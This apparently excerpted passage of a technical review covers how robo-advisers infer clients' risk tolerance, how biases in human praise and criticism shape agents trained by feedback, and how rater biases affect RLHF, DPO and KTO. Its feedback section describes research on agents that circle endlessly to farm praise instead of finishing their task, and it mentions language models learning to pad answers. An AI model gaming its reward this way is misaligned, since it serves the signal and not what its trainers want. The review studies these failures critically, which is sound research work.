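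Yu and colleagues first applied the method to portfolios that another program had built. The program targeted annual returns of 10, 20 or 30 per cent using 10, 50 or 100 stocks, and produced 425 daily portfolios for each of the nine combinations. Higher targets generally led to higher estimates of risk tolerance, as they should, but three of the nine estimates changed sharply when markets fell in March 2020. Portfolios with more stocks tended to have lower estimates, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to a numerical effect.

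They then studied seven mutual funds, using quarterly holdings from 2010 to 2020 grouped into 11 industrial sectors or five statistical factors. The funds' ranking by estimated risk tolerance roughly matched their ranking by how strongly they move with the market, a standard measure of risk.

This shows that the method can recognise a risky portfolio, but not that it has found anyone's risk preference. Two of the funds track the S&P 500, so they hold large American companies in proportion to their weight in the index, regardless of anyone's attitude to risk. Yet their estimated risk tolerance, by sector, ranged from 0.2 to 0.5, equivalent to a κ between 5 and 2. The funds followed the same rule throughout, so a change in risk preference probably doesn't explain the variation. Neither test used individual investors' accounts.

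### Inferring expectations as well

In a follow-up paper, *Robo-Advising*, Wang and Yu (2021) try to infer both risk tolerance and expected returns. This is difficult because the best portfolio depends only on the product of the two. In the example above, a 60 per cent share implies that risk tolerance times expected excess return is 0.024. The investor could have a risk tolerance of 0.48 and expect an excess return of 5 per cent, or have a risk tolerance of 0.8 and expect 3 per cent.

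Wang and Yu alternate between fitting expected returns with risk tolerance fixed and fitting risk tolerance with those returns fixed. But alternating adds no information. For example, if the starting guess for risk tolerance is 0.8, fitting the 60 per cent share exactly gives an expected return of 3 per cent. With that return fixed, 0.8 already fits, so the estimate of risk tolerance doesn't change. Wang and Yu report that the starting guess affects their estimates of expected return.

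Because of restrictions on client data, they too used the S&P 500, treating it as the portfolio of the whole market. Strategies built on the estimates earned more per unit of risk than two simpler strategies between 2016 and 2021. But some of these strategies ended up holding every stock in equal amounts, so their success is weak evidence that the inferred expectations were right.

Investors may also care about more than risk and return. In *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data*, Cha, Pham and colleagues (2025) estimate risk aversion together with trading costs and a preference for environmentally and socially responsible companies. They prove that the data determine risk aversion and trading costs if the researcher fixes the scale of the parameters and market conditions vary enough to change which assets the investor holds. The proof assumes the investor's expected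 returns and variances are known, which avoids the hardest part of the problem. In tests on simulated investors, the method recovered trading costs accurately but the preference for responsible companies only partly. The model is still Markowitz's, with no reference point or loss aversion.

### When is it worth asking?

A robo-adviser can ask a client to choose a new portfolio instead of relying on old ones. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) models a program that decides each month whether to pick a portfolio itself or ask the investor to pick. Asking improves the program's estimate of the investor's risk tolerance but takes the investor's time. An hour a month at the median American income was worth $29.51, or about 0.08 per cent of an average account of $37,500.

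The simulated market moves between low, medium and high volatility, and the investor's risk aversion may differ in each state. The risk aversion reflected in each choice varies randomly around its true value. The program prompts the investor to choose a portfolio a fixed number of times in each state, calculates the risk aversion that each choice implies, and averages the results. After that, it chooses portfolios without the investor's input.

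The general guarantee that Alsabah and colleagues prove is very cautious. In their simulation, risk aversion (measured as κ/2) can take 62 values between 2.2 and 8.3, and a single choice can be off by up to 3. The guarantee requires about 25,000 choices in each market state to find the right value with 95 per cent reliability. In practice, five were enough for the program to do almost as well within two years as one given the true values. The average of five choices is typically still off by about 0.8, but this hardly reduces the investor's reward.

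The program also did better than investors who chose for themselves, even when choosing cost them nothing, because averaging their choices removes random mistakes. But the model assumes that investors are right on average and share the program's beliefs about returns. If an investor is always too pessimistic about stocks, asking more often only strengthens the program's mistaken inference that the investor dislikes risk.

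### When risk tolerance drifts

Alsabah and colleagues' program eventually stops asking, which makes sense only if risk aversion stays the same. In Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, it changes with age, personal circumstances and the state of the economy. Clients also misreport it after unusual market returns:

stated κ = true κ × exp(−b × average monthly surprise)

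The surprise is the market's return minus its expected return, averaged since the last contact, and b measures how strongly the client reacts to it. Suppose the client with a κ of 2.08 has a b of 4, one of the values in the study. If the market has beaten expectations by 3 percentage points a month, the client reports 1.85, and the adviser puts 68 per cent in stocks instead of 60. If it has fallen short by the same amount, the client reports 2.35, and the adviser puts 53 per cent in stocks.

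κ changes more after bad returns, which Capponi and colleagues describe as loss aversion. But the share in stocks depends on 1/κ, so in this one-period example the good months change that share slightly more than the bad ones. The formula does not model loss aversion in prospect theory's sense.

Frequent contact keeps the adviser up to date but makes the answers more biased, because good and bad months have less time to cancel out. Capponi and colleagues prove that there is a best interval between contacts for an approximate measure of the adviser's error. Their examples include a market volatility of 20 per cent a year and a 5 per cent chance each month of a large personal change in risk aversion. With these values and b = 4, their formula gives:

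| Time between contacts | Average error in estimated risk tolerance |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 18% |
| 4 months | 12% |
| 12 months | 18% |

Robo-advisers discourage clients from changing their risk scores often. According to Capponi and colleagues, Wealthfront allows one change a month and encourages clients who attempt more than three a year to try another investment manager.

The optimal interval comes from a model, not from client data, and it depends on which changes count as bias. The model treats higher risk aversion in a recession as genuine, but higher risk aversion after a market fall as a mistake. Yet a client who has just lost a large part of their savings might have good reason to be more cautious. The client's stated risk aversion alone can't show whether their preferences have changed or they are overreacting.

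### Do questionnaires do better?

Questionnaires can collect information about beliefs and circumstances that a portfolio doesn't reveal. Wealthfront, for example, asks how clients would react to a large market loss and whether they care more about gains or losses. But clients have to imagine that loss, and Alsabah and colleagues cite Holt and Laury's 2002 finding that people tolerate more risk in hypothetical choices than in real ones.

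In a 2003 study, Yook and Everett gave the same investors six standard risk-tolerance questionnaires and found low correlations between the scores. This limits how well such scores can match the investments people hold. If the six questionnaires correlated at 0.3 with one another, for instance, their correlations with any single measure of holdings could average at most 0.65.

Even a direct comparison of questionnaire answers with holdings would be hard to interpret. If a client's answers suggest caution but they have 90 per cent in stocks, the questionnaire may be wrong, or they may expect very high returns, or they may not have looked at the account for years. A close match wouldn't be conclusive either, because an adviser may have used the questionnaire to choose the portfolio. The most useful comparison would be with choices clients made themselves, taking into account the returns they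 expected at the time.

### Other reasons to hold 60 per cent in stocks

Very different investors can choose the same portfolio. In the table, stocks actually have an expected excess return of 5 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent. For simplicity, we assume that each year they either gain 25 per cent or lose 15 per cent relative to the safe account, with equal probability.

| Investor with 60% in stocks | κ |
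|---|---|
| Judges returns and volatility correctly | 2.08 |
| Expects an excess return of only 3% | 1.25 |
| Counts costs or a dislike of the companies as 2 percentage points a year | 1.25 |
| Weighs losses 1.27 times as much as gains | 1.25 |
| Is overconfident and expects a volatility of only 15% | 3.70 |
| Has never changed the default portfolio | Unknown |

In the fourth row, loss aversion reduces the apparent excess return from 5 per cent to 0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 1.27 × 15 ≈ 3 per cent, so an adviser who ignored loss aversion would overestimate κ. The overconfident investor dislikes risk more than most of the others but doesn't see how much they are taking, so an adviser who ignored the overconfidence would underestimate κ.

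Loss aversion can also explain why some people own no stocks, which κ can't. Suppose an investor has no other aversion to risk but weighs losses 2.25 times as much as gains, as in the 1992 estimates. For every $100 in stocks, a year's even chance of gaining $25 or losing $15 is worth 0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 15 ≈ −4.4, so they don't buy. If they check their account only every two years, they have a 25 per cent chance of seeing a gain of $56, a 50 per cent chance of a gain of $6 and a 25 per cent chance of a loss of $28. The value is now about +1.6, so they buy. Benartzi and Thaler called this combination of loss aversion and frequent checking myopic loss aversion in 1995. To infer λ from a portfolio, a learner would therefore have to know how often the investor checks it.

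Some advisers already assume that their clients are loss-averse. Alsabah and colleagues report that one method used by Schwab, a large American broker, weights losses twice as heavily as equal gains. But a weight that is the same for everyone doesn't show how loss-averse a particular client is.

Defaults obscure investors' preferences because changing a portfolio takes effort. In the Markowitz model, the yearly cost of holding the wrong risky share, as a fraction of the account, is (κ × v / 2) × (actual share − best share)², where κ is risk aversion and v is the variance of the risky asset's return. If an account holds $37,500 with a default share of 60 per cent, and changing it takes an hour the investor values at $29.51, one year's benefit doesn't justify the change when the best share is between about 48 and 75 per cent. Even a perfectly rational investor with correct beliefs could therefore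 leave the default untouched with any κ from about 1.7 to 2.6.

Investors who don't trade can also appear to have changed their risk tolerance. Suppose someone has $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in a safe account, and stocks rise by 20 per cent. If they do nothing, their share in stocks rises to 64 per cent and the κ implied by the portfolio falls from 2.08 to 1.94. Capponi and colleagues suggest estimating clients' bias from how the stock share in their past portfolios changed after market movements. Unless the researcher removes the change caused by price movements alone, people who never traded will seem to have become bolder when prices rose.

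Records of trades are more informative than holdings alone. With a constant κ and unchanged beliefs, the investor in the example would sell $4,800 of stocks to return to 60 per cent. An inert investor would do nothing, and one who chases trends would buy more. But buying more might also be a reasonable response to good news about future returns.

Changing how people invest can provide further evidence about their risk tolerance. Alsabah and colleagues describe a 2019 study by D'Acunto and colleagues in which a robo-adviser proposed portfolios that investors could accept or override. Investors who adopted the robo-adviser diversified more, chased trends less and were less prone to sell winning stocks while keeping losing ones. This suggests that they weren't strongly attached to their old habits. But people who accept whatever a program proposes would show the same improvement, so their new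 portfolios may reflect the program more than their own risk tolerance.

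## How are praise and criticism of a learning agent biased?

People can also show an agent, such as a robot or a game character, what they want by judging what it does. In this kind of training, called evaluative feedback, a person sends positive or negative signals as the agent acts. The simplest way to use these signals is to treat each one as a reward and let the agent maximise the total. This works only if people give praise and criticism the way a reward function would, which they mostly don't.

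### More praise than criticism

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot learned by Q-learning. Trainers couldn't control its actions, but they could send it a signal between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse. On average, 69.8 per cent of the signals were positive.

Most trainers already favoured praise in the first quarter of the session, well before the robot was behaving correctly, so its improvement with training doesn't explain the early praise. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, and several trainers said they believed it would learn better from positive feedback. People may also have given up on criticism because the robot didn't visibly react to it. If so, a more responsive robot would get more criticism.

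*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports on 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a steep hill. Forty-five gave more praise than criticism, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear even ten lines a game, yet their trainers gave more praise than criticism.

### Agents that never finish

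Suppose an agent gets 0.5 for every step it spends walking in a circle, and 1 for finishing the task, after which the signals stop. With a discount factor of 0.9, circling for ever is worth

0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5

Even one step from the end, the agent does better by circling than by finishing. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling is worth 50. Finishing is better only if the discount factor is below 0.5.

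Trainers can create such a loop unintentionally. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) describe an owner who gives a dog a biscuit for each step along the path to the house. If stepping back carries no penalty, a dog that only wants biscuits can step back and forth, earn a biscuit each time it steps forward, and never go inside.

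Knox and Stone tested how common these loops are by asking people online to teach a simulated robot the shortest route through a small maze. The robot continually updated its prediction of the trainer's feedback and planned to maximise the predicted total. The higher the discount factor, the fewer robots learned to reach the goal reliably. For 35 of the 42 trainers, the feedback contained at least one loop with a positive total, so a robot that didn't discount the future would never have finished.

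The trainers adapted their feedback to the robot's discount factor. When the robot considered only immediate feedback, all ten trainers gave more praise than criticism, but at discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more criticism. A learner therefore can't measure a trainer's positivity with one agent and subtract the same amount with another. The adaptation was also insufficient, since half of the mostly critical trainers still left a positive loop.

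One remedy is for the agent to ignore future feedback. TAMER, a method Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, predicts the feedback for each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction. Future praise doesn't affect the choice, so it can't make circling more attractive than finishing. But the trainer has to teach every step, because the agent learns which actions the trainer approves of and not the goal those actions serve.

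Knox and Stone's other remedy is to return the agent to the start whenever it finishes and count the next round's praise as part of its future reward, so that finishing no longer ends the praise. The dog would then earn a biscuit at every step by repeatedly following the path to the house, twice as many as it would earn by walking back and forth.

In a test with 107 trainers, this made robots about equally successful at every discount factor below 1. Those with a discount factor of 0.99 also seemed to learn where the goal was. When the researchers blocked the usual route, nine of the 19 successfully trained robots at 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower discount factors.

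This success depended on recalculating the value of every position in the maze many times per step, which is impractical in large tasks. When the program mostly updated positions near the robot, the median number of steps before the robot first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250. Knox and Stone suspect that praise was again the cause. Unexplored positions started with a value of zero, so places where the robot had already collected praise looked better than unexplored ones.

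Giving only criticism would also remove positive loops, but the agent would then try to end the task as quickly as possible, even by failing.

The amount of praise may also depend on what the robot looks like. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm picking up and moving a soft toy. The robot had either a plain face or a cute one with large eyes, and half the recordings showed failures. People gave the cute robot 2.65 positive signals for every negative one, and the plain robot 1.71. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061 one-sided, about 0.12 two-sided).

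Eggers and colleagues also tried a version of TAMER that randomly turns some praise into criticism if a trainer often praises bad actions. It did better than ordinary TAMER in a small test in a grid game. But it needs access to the task's true reward to identify bad actions, and a program with that access has little need for a trainer.

### Praise depends on what the trainer expects

Both of Knox and Stone's remedies treat a trainer's feedback as a fixed judgement of each action. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that the same action can get praise or criticism depending on how the agent behaved before.

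The researchers asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain forbidden cells. After each step, trainers set a slider between −50 (severe punishment) and 50 (generous reward). The dog followed a script. In the first two rounds, it either walked straight through the forbidden cells, made an unnecessary detour around them, or took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog made the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback on its first step.

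MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage of an action. This is the long-run value of taking the action now and then behaving as usual, minus the long-run value of simply behaving as usual:

advantage = Q(situation, action) − V(situation)

Suppose that crossing the forbidden cells is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. The table compares the advantage of the detour with the feedback that trainers gave:

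| Dog's earlier behaviour | Value of that behaviour | Advantage of the detour | Average feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the forbidden cells | 0 | +6 | +9.8 |
| Made the detour | 6 | 0 | −18.3 |
| Took the shortest route | 10 | −4 | −10.8 |

The advantage correctly predicts praise in the first row and criticism in the third. It also explains why praise might fade as an agent learns. When a dog that used to cross the forbidden cells takes the detour half the time, its usual behaviour is worth 3, and the detour's advantage has fallen from 6 to 3. Once the dog always takes the detour, the advantage is zero and predicts no praise.

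But the second row doesn't fit the claim that feedback equals the advantage. The dog did exactly what it had done before, so trainers should have given no feedback, yet they criticised it at least as strongly as the dog that had got worse. Perhaps they were losing patience with a dog that ignored them. The experiment is good evidence that expectations affect feedback, but it only weakly supports the more specific claim about the advantage.

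### Learning from feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues built their proposal into a learning method called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Many policy-gradient programs estimate each action's advantage from the rewards that follow it, but COACH uses the trainer's feedback instead. Praise makes the action just taken more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence has no effect.

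If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the agent's behaviour settles at a local optimum, which no small change can improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a variant that also applies each signal to earlier actions.

In theory, COACH also learns the same behaviour on average if a trainer adds a fixed bonus, such as 0.5, to every signal. Making one action more likely makes the others less likely, so equal boosts to all of them cancel out. A trainer who is generous only about certain actions would still mislead it.

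One of the researchers used COACH to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. It also forgot behaviours when the trainer praised them. Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 8 for staying still and 5 for moving forward. The robot stays still, and the trainer, who by now expects this, gives it mild praise of 1. Because 1 is lower than 8, TAMER lowers its prediction for staying still. If the prediction falls below 5, the robot moves forward. COACH would have made staying still more likely for the same feedback.

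The demonstration used a single trainer, who knew both methods and used techniques that COACH was designed to exploit, so it doesn't show how well COACH works with ordinary users.

### Putting the habits into an observation model

COACH learns how to behave without working out what the trainer wants. To infer a reward from feedback, a learner has to undo the trainer's comparison with earlier behaviour. In the dog example, if feedback equalled the advantage, adding the value of the dog's earlier behaviour to the feedback would give 6 in every row. The learner must estimate this baseline as the trainer sees it, and a trainer who has watched only a few rounds may misjudge how the agent usually behaves.

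Praise and criticism may also need separate weights. Suppose a trainer praises at full strength but criticises at half strength. An action that is equally likely to turn out 4 better or 4 worse than expected then gets +4 or −2. Its feedback averages +1, although the action is on average no better than the agent's usual behaviour. An agent trained this way would learn to gamble, even if its trainer were risk-neutral. A learner that knew the weights could correct for this by doubling the criticism. But if the learner sees little criticism, it can't tell from the feedback alone whether the trainer is lenient or the agent is doing well. Thomaz and colleagues could tell only because they knew the correct recipe.

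Silence is informative too, but it means different things from different people. Loftin et al. (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, observed that some trainers stay silent when an action is right and others when it is wrong. Take two trainers who never praise a wrong action or criticise a right one, and suppose that right and wrong actions are equally likely beforehand:

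| | Praises right actions | Criticises wrong actions | Chance that an action met with silence was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer A | 80% of the time | 30% of the time | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7) = 22% |
| Trainer B | 30% of the time | 80% of the time | 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2) = 78% |

A program that treats silence as a reward of zero loses this information. Loftin et al. developed algorithms that account for the trainer's strategy. In user studies, these algorithms learned a task made up of separate choices faster than algorithms that treated feedback as a number to maximise.

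However, MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this approach assumes feedback doesn't depend on the agent's current behaviour. If trainer A praised an action ten times and then stopped, the model would count each later silence as evidence that the action was wrong, even though the trainer may just have come to expect the action.

### Is feedback a reward or a message?

Ho and colleagues question whether all of this is bias. In their view, people use feedback to communicate which actions are right, not as a reward to be maximised. A biscuit for each step towards the house then accurately tells a dog which way to go, and a dog that walks back and forth to earn more biscuits has misunderstood. A learner designed on this view uses Bayes' rule to infer the behaviour the trainer has in mind, instead of a reward.

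Positive loops can distinguish the two readings. Someone who wants to motivate a biscuit-maximising dog should cut the biscuits for intermediate steps once the dog starts to exploit them, while someone who is sending messages has no such reason to cut them. Ho and colleagues had people judge single actions, train a dog programmed to improve, and teach programs that treated feedback either as reward or as a message. Across these experiments, people strongly tended to use feedback as communication. Knox and Stone's critical trainers also fit this account, because they still left positive loops.

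Other evidence supports this. In the cake-baking study, trainers could attach a signal to a particular object, and 15 of the 18 gave signals to an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Thomaz and colleagues interpret this as advice about what to pick up next, although the instructions had described the signals as feedback. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the same message. People would have little reason to expect this if punishment worked only as an incentive.

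But even if people use feedback to communicate, we still need to model bias. Trainers who had seen the virtual dog cross the forbidden cells tended to praise its detour, whereas a trainer who marked each step as right or wrong would have criticised it in all three groups. People also mostly praised a robot that was still getting the recipe wrong, which an impartial marker would not have done. The best-supported view is that people use praise and criticism to tell an agent how it should behave, and that their expectations and their wish to encourage it affect the feedback they give.

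Feedback therefore mainly shows a reward learner what behaviour the trainer has in mind. Inferring a reward from that behaviour is as hard as inferring one from a demonstration.

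## How are anchoring and overconfidence handled when people rate or compare outputs?

Trainers judged the virtual dog's detour differently depending on what the dog had done before. People who score a series of finished outputs, such as essays or chatbot answers, can have a similar habit, because one score pulls the next towards it. This is a form of anchoring. The simplest observation model for it is a weighted average, for example

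rating = 0.7 × true value + 0.3 × previous rating

An answer worth 6 to the rater then gets 6.9 after a 9 and 4.8 after a 2. The order of the answers can also reverse their ranking. An answer worth 5 gets 6.2 after a 9, so it beats the answer worth 6 if that one followed a 2.

A learner that knows the weights can recover the true value by subtracting 0.3 times the previous rating from the current one and dividing the result by 0.7. To estimate the weights, it could have the rater score the same answer at two different points in the sequence. In the example, the rating changes by 2.1 when the previous rating changes by 7, and 2.1 / 7 = 0.3.

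This correction makes random errors 43 per cent larger, because it divides them by 0.7 too. And if the rater doesn't anchor at all, it changes an accurate rating of 6 that follows a 9 to 4.7. With many raters, it is safer to shuffle the order of the answers separately for each one. Anchoring then adds about the same amount to every answer's average rating, so the ranking stays the same.

In *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010) start from the finding that people can't use a rating scale in an absolute way and rely on reference points from recent experience. They developed ways to remove the influence of those reference points after the ratings are collected, and report that their techniques cut the error in human judgements by over 20 per cent. However, researchers can measure this error only where they know the correct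 answer.

### Overconfident raters

Some learners also ask how sure a rater is that one answer beats another. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model converts a probability P into a reward gap:

gap = ln(P / (1 − P))

A rater's stated confidence of 90 per cent implies a gap of ln 9 ≈ 2.20. If this rater is right only 75 per cent of the time when they say 90, the gap should be ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so their overconfidence has doubled it. If the same factor applies at every level of confidence, this rater is right about 91 per cent of the time when they say 99.

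Doubling every gap leaves a rater's ranking unchanged, so it does harm mainly when raters are combined. Suppose our overconfident rater is 90 per cent sure that A is better, and two well-calibrated raters are each 70 per cent sure that B is. The three gaps sum to 2.20 − 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.50 in favour of A. Correcting the overconfident rater's gap to 1.10 changes the sum to 0.60 in favour of B.

The correction again depends on knowing when the rater was right. For matters of taste, the learner could ask the same question a week later, but this would test only whether the rater is consistent. Someone who always says "90 per cent" may be overconfident, or may feel more strongly than other raters.

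### How language models learn from comparisons

Most developers of chatbots avoid scores and ask people which of two answers is better. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has four steps:

1. Developers train a language model to predict text and then to imitate good example answers. The result is the reference model.
2. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one.
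3. A second program, the reward model, learns to score answers. If one answer scores d points more than another, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) of winning the comparison. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.
4. The language model learns to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the reference model.

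Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular shortcut that skips the reward model. It makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, relative to the reference model.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists several biases that could affect raters, including risk aversion, short-sightedness and a tendency to favour whatever came first or last. Tired raters may also assume that longer answers are better. If a longer answer beats an equally good shorter one three times out of four, the reward model will score it 1.1 points higher, and the language model will learn to pad its answers. The same paper calls learning a model of the relevant biases an "ambitious approach". RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* adds that people's preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how the question is framed, so even an unbiased rater may not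 give the reward model a stable target.

### Trusting some comparisons less

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, chose a less ambitious approach. They keep the Boltzmann model but give each comparison its own β. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the person's choice, and then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

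The threshold θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half, and k sets how sharply β falls around that point. For example, with θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets a β of 0.05. The judge looks at the answer the person picked as well as the question, so someone who avoids the trap in a tricky question keeps a high β.

Horter and colleagues used two data sets of questions designed to trigger biases. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, including anchoring and overconfidence. They also used 29 biases from CogBias, which has about 30,000 cases. They turned each question into a choice between the correct answer and a typically biased one. They simulated the annotators' labels, marking the biased answer as preferred in three out of four. They then trained a reward model on these labels and a language model on the reward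 model's scores.

On CogBias, the untrained language model had given the correct answer 42.4 per cent of the time. The table shows the percentage after training:

| Biased labels for each correct one | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 53.5 |

Neither other fixed values of β nor random ones did better than β = 1. On BRU, with three biased labels for each correct one, the adjusted version scored 49.2 per cent and the others about 10 per cent. The adjusted version also beat the untrained model on BRU by 8.3 points, but with only 21 test questions this difference was not significant.

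If three labels favour the biased answer and one favours the correct answer, the reward model scores the correct answer higher only if the correct label's β is more than three times that of each biased label. A fixed β can't meet this condition because it is the same for every label. With the θ and k above, judgements of 0.2 and 0.8 give a ratio of 20, which is enough. Less certain judgements of 0.4 and 0.6 give a ratio of 2.7, so the biased answer still wins.

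Lowering β discounts a suspicious label but doesn't model the direction of the bias. Even with a β of 0.05, a choice is still weak evidence for the answer the person picked, so if every rater fell for the trap, no positive β would recover the correct answer. A model of the direction could in principle do so, but someone would have to supply the size of the bias. If the learner knew that some feature of the biased answer was worth 2 points in people's choices but nothing to them on reflection, a three-to-one majority for that answer would imply a gap of 1.1 − 2 = −0.9, and the correct answer would come out ahead.

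In the adjusted formula, β is better thought of as a weight on the evidence. The formula isn't strictly an observation model, because β depends on the choice it is supposed to predict. If the correct answer is worth 1 point more, a β of 0.95 gives it a 72 per cent chance of being chosen, and a β of 0.05 gives the biased answer a 49 per cent chance. The two probabilities add up to 121 per cent, when they should add up to 100.

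The adjustment therefore depends heavily on the judge. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples per bias to find the types where the judge's verdicts needed reversing. After these reversals, the judge correctly identified the more biased of two answers on CogBias 82 per cent of the time. The adjustment improved results over a fixed β by more than 80 points for the 21 types where the judge's accuracy exceeded 85 per cent, but by at most 1 point for the four types where it was close to guessing. With equal numbers of biased and correct labels, the trained model's accuracy (82.7 per cent) was almost the same as the judge's. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the judge's knowledge of the correct answers and not from the simulated people. Training on the judge's verdicts alone would have been a useful comparison.

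The experiment is good evidence that a competent judge can protect a language model from bad labels on questions with a correct answer. We can learn little from it about preferences, where the judge would have to decide that someone's choice doesn't reflect what they want.

### A training loss shaped like prospect theory

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) used prospect theory differently in *KTO*. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation, trains the language model directly, without a reward model. It needs only a label of good or bad for each answer instead of comparisons between answers.

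Let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become since training began, and let z be the average of r over the answers the model now produces. KTO treats z as the reference point and assigns the values

good answer: 1 / (1 + exp(−c × (r − z)))

bad answer: 1 / (1 + exp(−c × (z − r)))

Training then maximises the average value. The setting c, usually 0.1, determines how quickly the curve flattens. At 0.1, raising r from z to z + 10 lifts the value of a good answer from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from z + 30 to z + 40 adds only 0.03. The curve flattens on both sides of the reference point, as prospect theory's does.

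However, KTO leaves out much of prospect theory. It has no probability weighting, because people never see the probabilities of a language model's answers. It also replaces the theory's power function, which made training unstable, with an S-shaped logistic curve. Loss aversion appears only as an optional weight on bad answers, and the default weights are equal. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving good answers up to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. They suggest giving bad answers more weight when the aim is to avoid toxic text.

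KTO did as well as DPO or better on language models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though a label carries less information than a comparison. To see whether the curve matters, the researchers changed parts of the method and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model. These are its scores on a test of school mathematics and a mixed test of reasoning:

| Training method | Mathematics | Reasoning |
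|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a curve that flattens only for gains | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with double weight on bad answers | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with double weight on good answers | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The results clearly depend on the S shape, and somewhat on the reference point. The version that weights bad answers twice as much as good ones, close to the 1992 estimate of 2.25 for human loss aversion, did worse than the neutral version on both tests, so the results don't depend on human loss aversion.

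The S-shaped curve may help by limiting the influence of outliers, a benefit that doesn't depend on how people feel about gains and losses. Where the curve is flat, an example barely affects training. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that KTO therefore largely ignores a "good" answer to which the model assigns a very low probability, and such an answer may be mislabeled. The comparison did not include another curve that flattens at both ends but was chosen for reasons other than prospect theory.

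The researchers also argue that DPO and other successful methods work partly because they already reflect human biases. But their definition of a "human-aware" loss requires only a reference point and a value that never falls as r rises. It doesn't require loss aversion or any particular curvature. *Humanline* (2025), a later extension that adds distorted perception of probabilities, concludes that all commonly used methods encode a prospect-theory model of utility. If nearly every method is human-aware, that property can't explain much about why some work better than others.

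### Does KTO infer what people want?

KTO has no observation model, so it takes each label at face value. Its curve describes how much the training process gains from making an answer more or less likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves say that a curve fitted to monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from one that describes how people perceive the quality of text.

A loss function modelled on human decision-making doesn't correct human bias. The researchers prove that when labels conflict, KTO with equal weights moves the model towards the answer the majority prefers. If there are three biased labels for each correct one, as in the simulation by Horter and colleagues, the majority prefers the biased answer.

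They also prove that comparisons can't reveal the values that prospect theory would assign. Suppose two answers to a question are worth either 0 and 1 to someone, or 5 and 6. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same choices in both cases, so comparisons can't distinguish them. But on an S-shaped curve with its reference point at 0 and c = 1, the first pair has values of 0.50 and 0.73, and the second has values of 0.993 and 0.998. Getting the better answer instead of the worse one would therefore matter far more to the person in the first case.

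Later variants separate the loss from human wants more clearly. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) applies the method to image generators, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to another kind of language model. The curve used in the loss was inspired by human gamblers, but it can evidently be useful where no human preference is involved. In *Step-KTO* (2025), the label comes from checking a mathematical answer against the solution, and in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), it comes from running code.

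In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) use a similar loss to train simulated robots from labels of safe and unsafe behaviour. They describe its two weights as reflecting loss aversion, but set them from the numbers of safe and unsafe examples, without measuring how strongly the labellers disliked danger.

### Evidence from real annotators

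Much of the recent work on annotators' biases does not measure them. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that collecting preferences is a form of survey design, so the wording and layout of the questions deserve the same scrutiny as in a survey. Their evidence is a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017, which they find contain too little detail for outsiders to evaluate the process.

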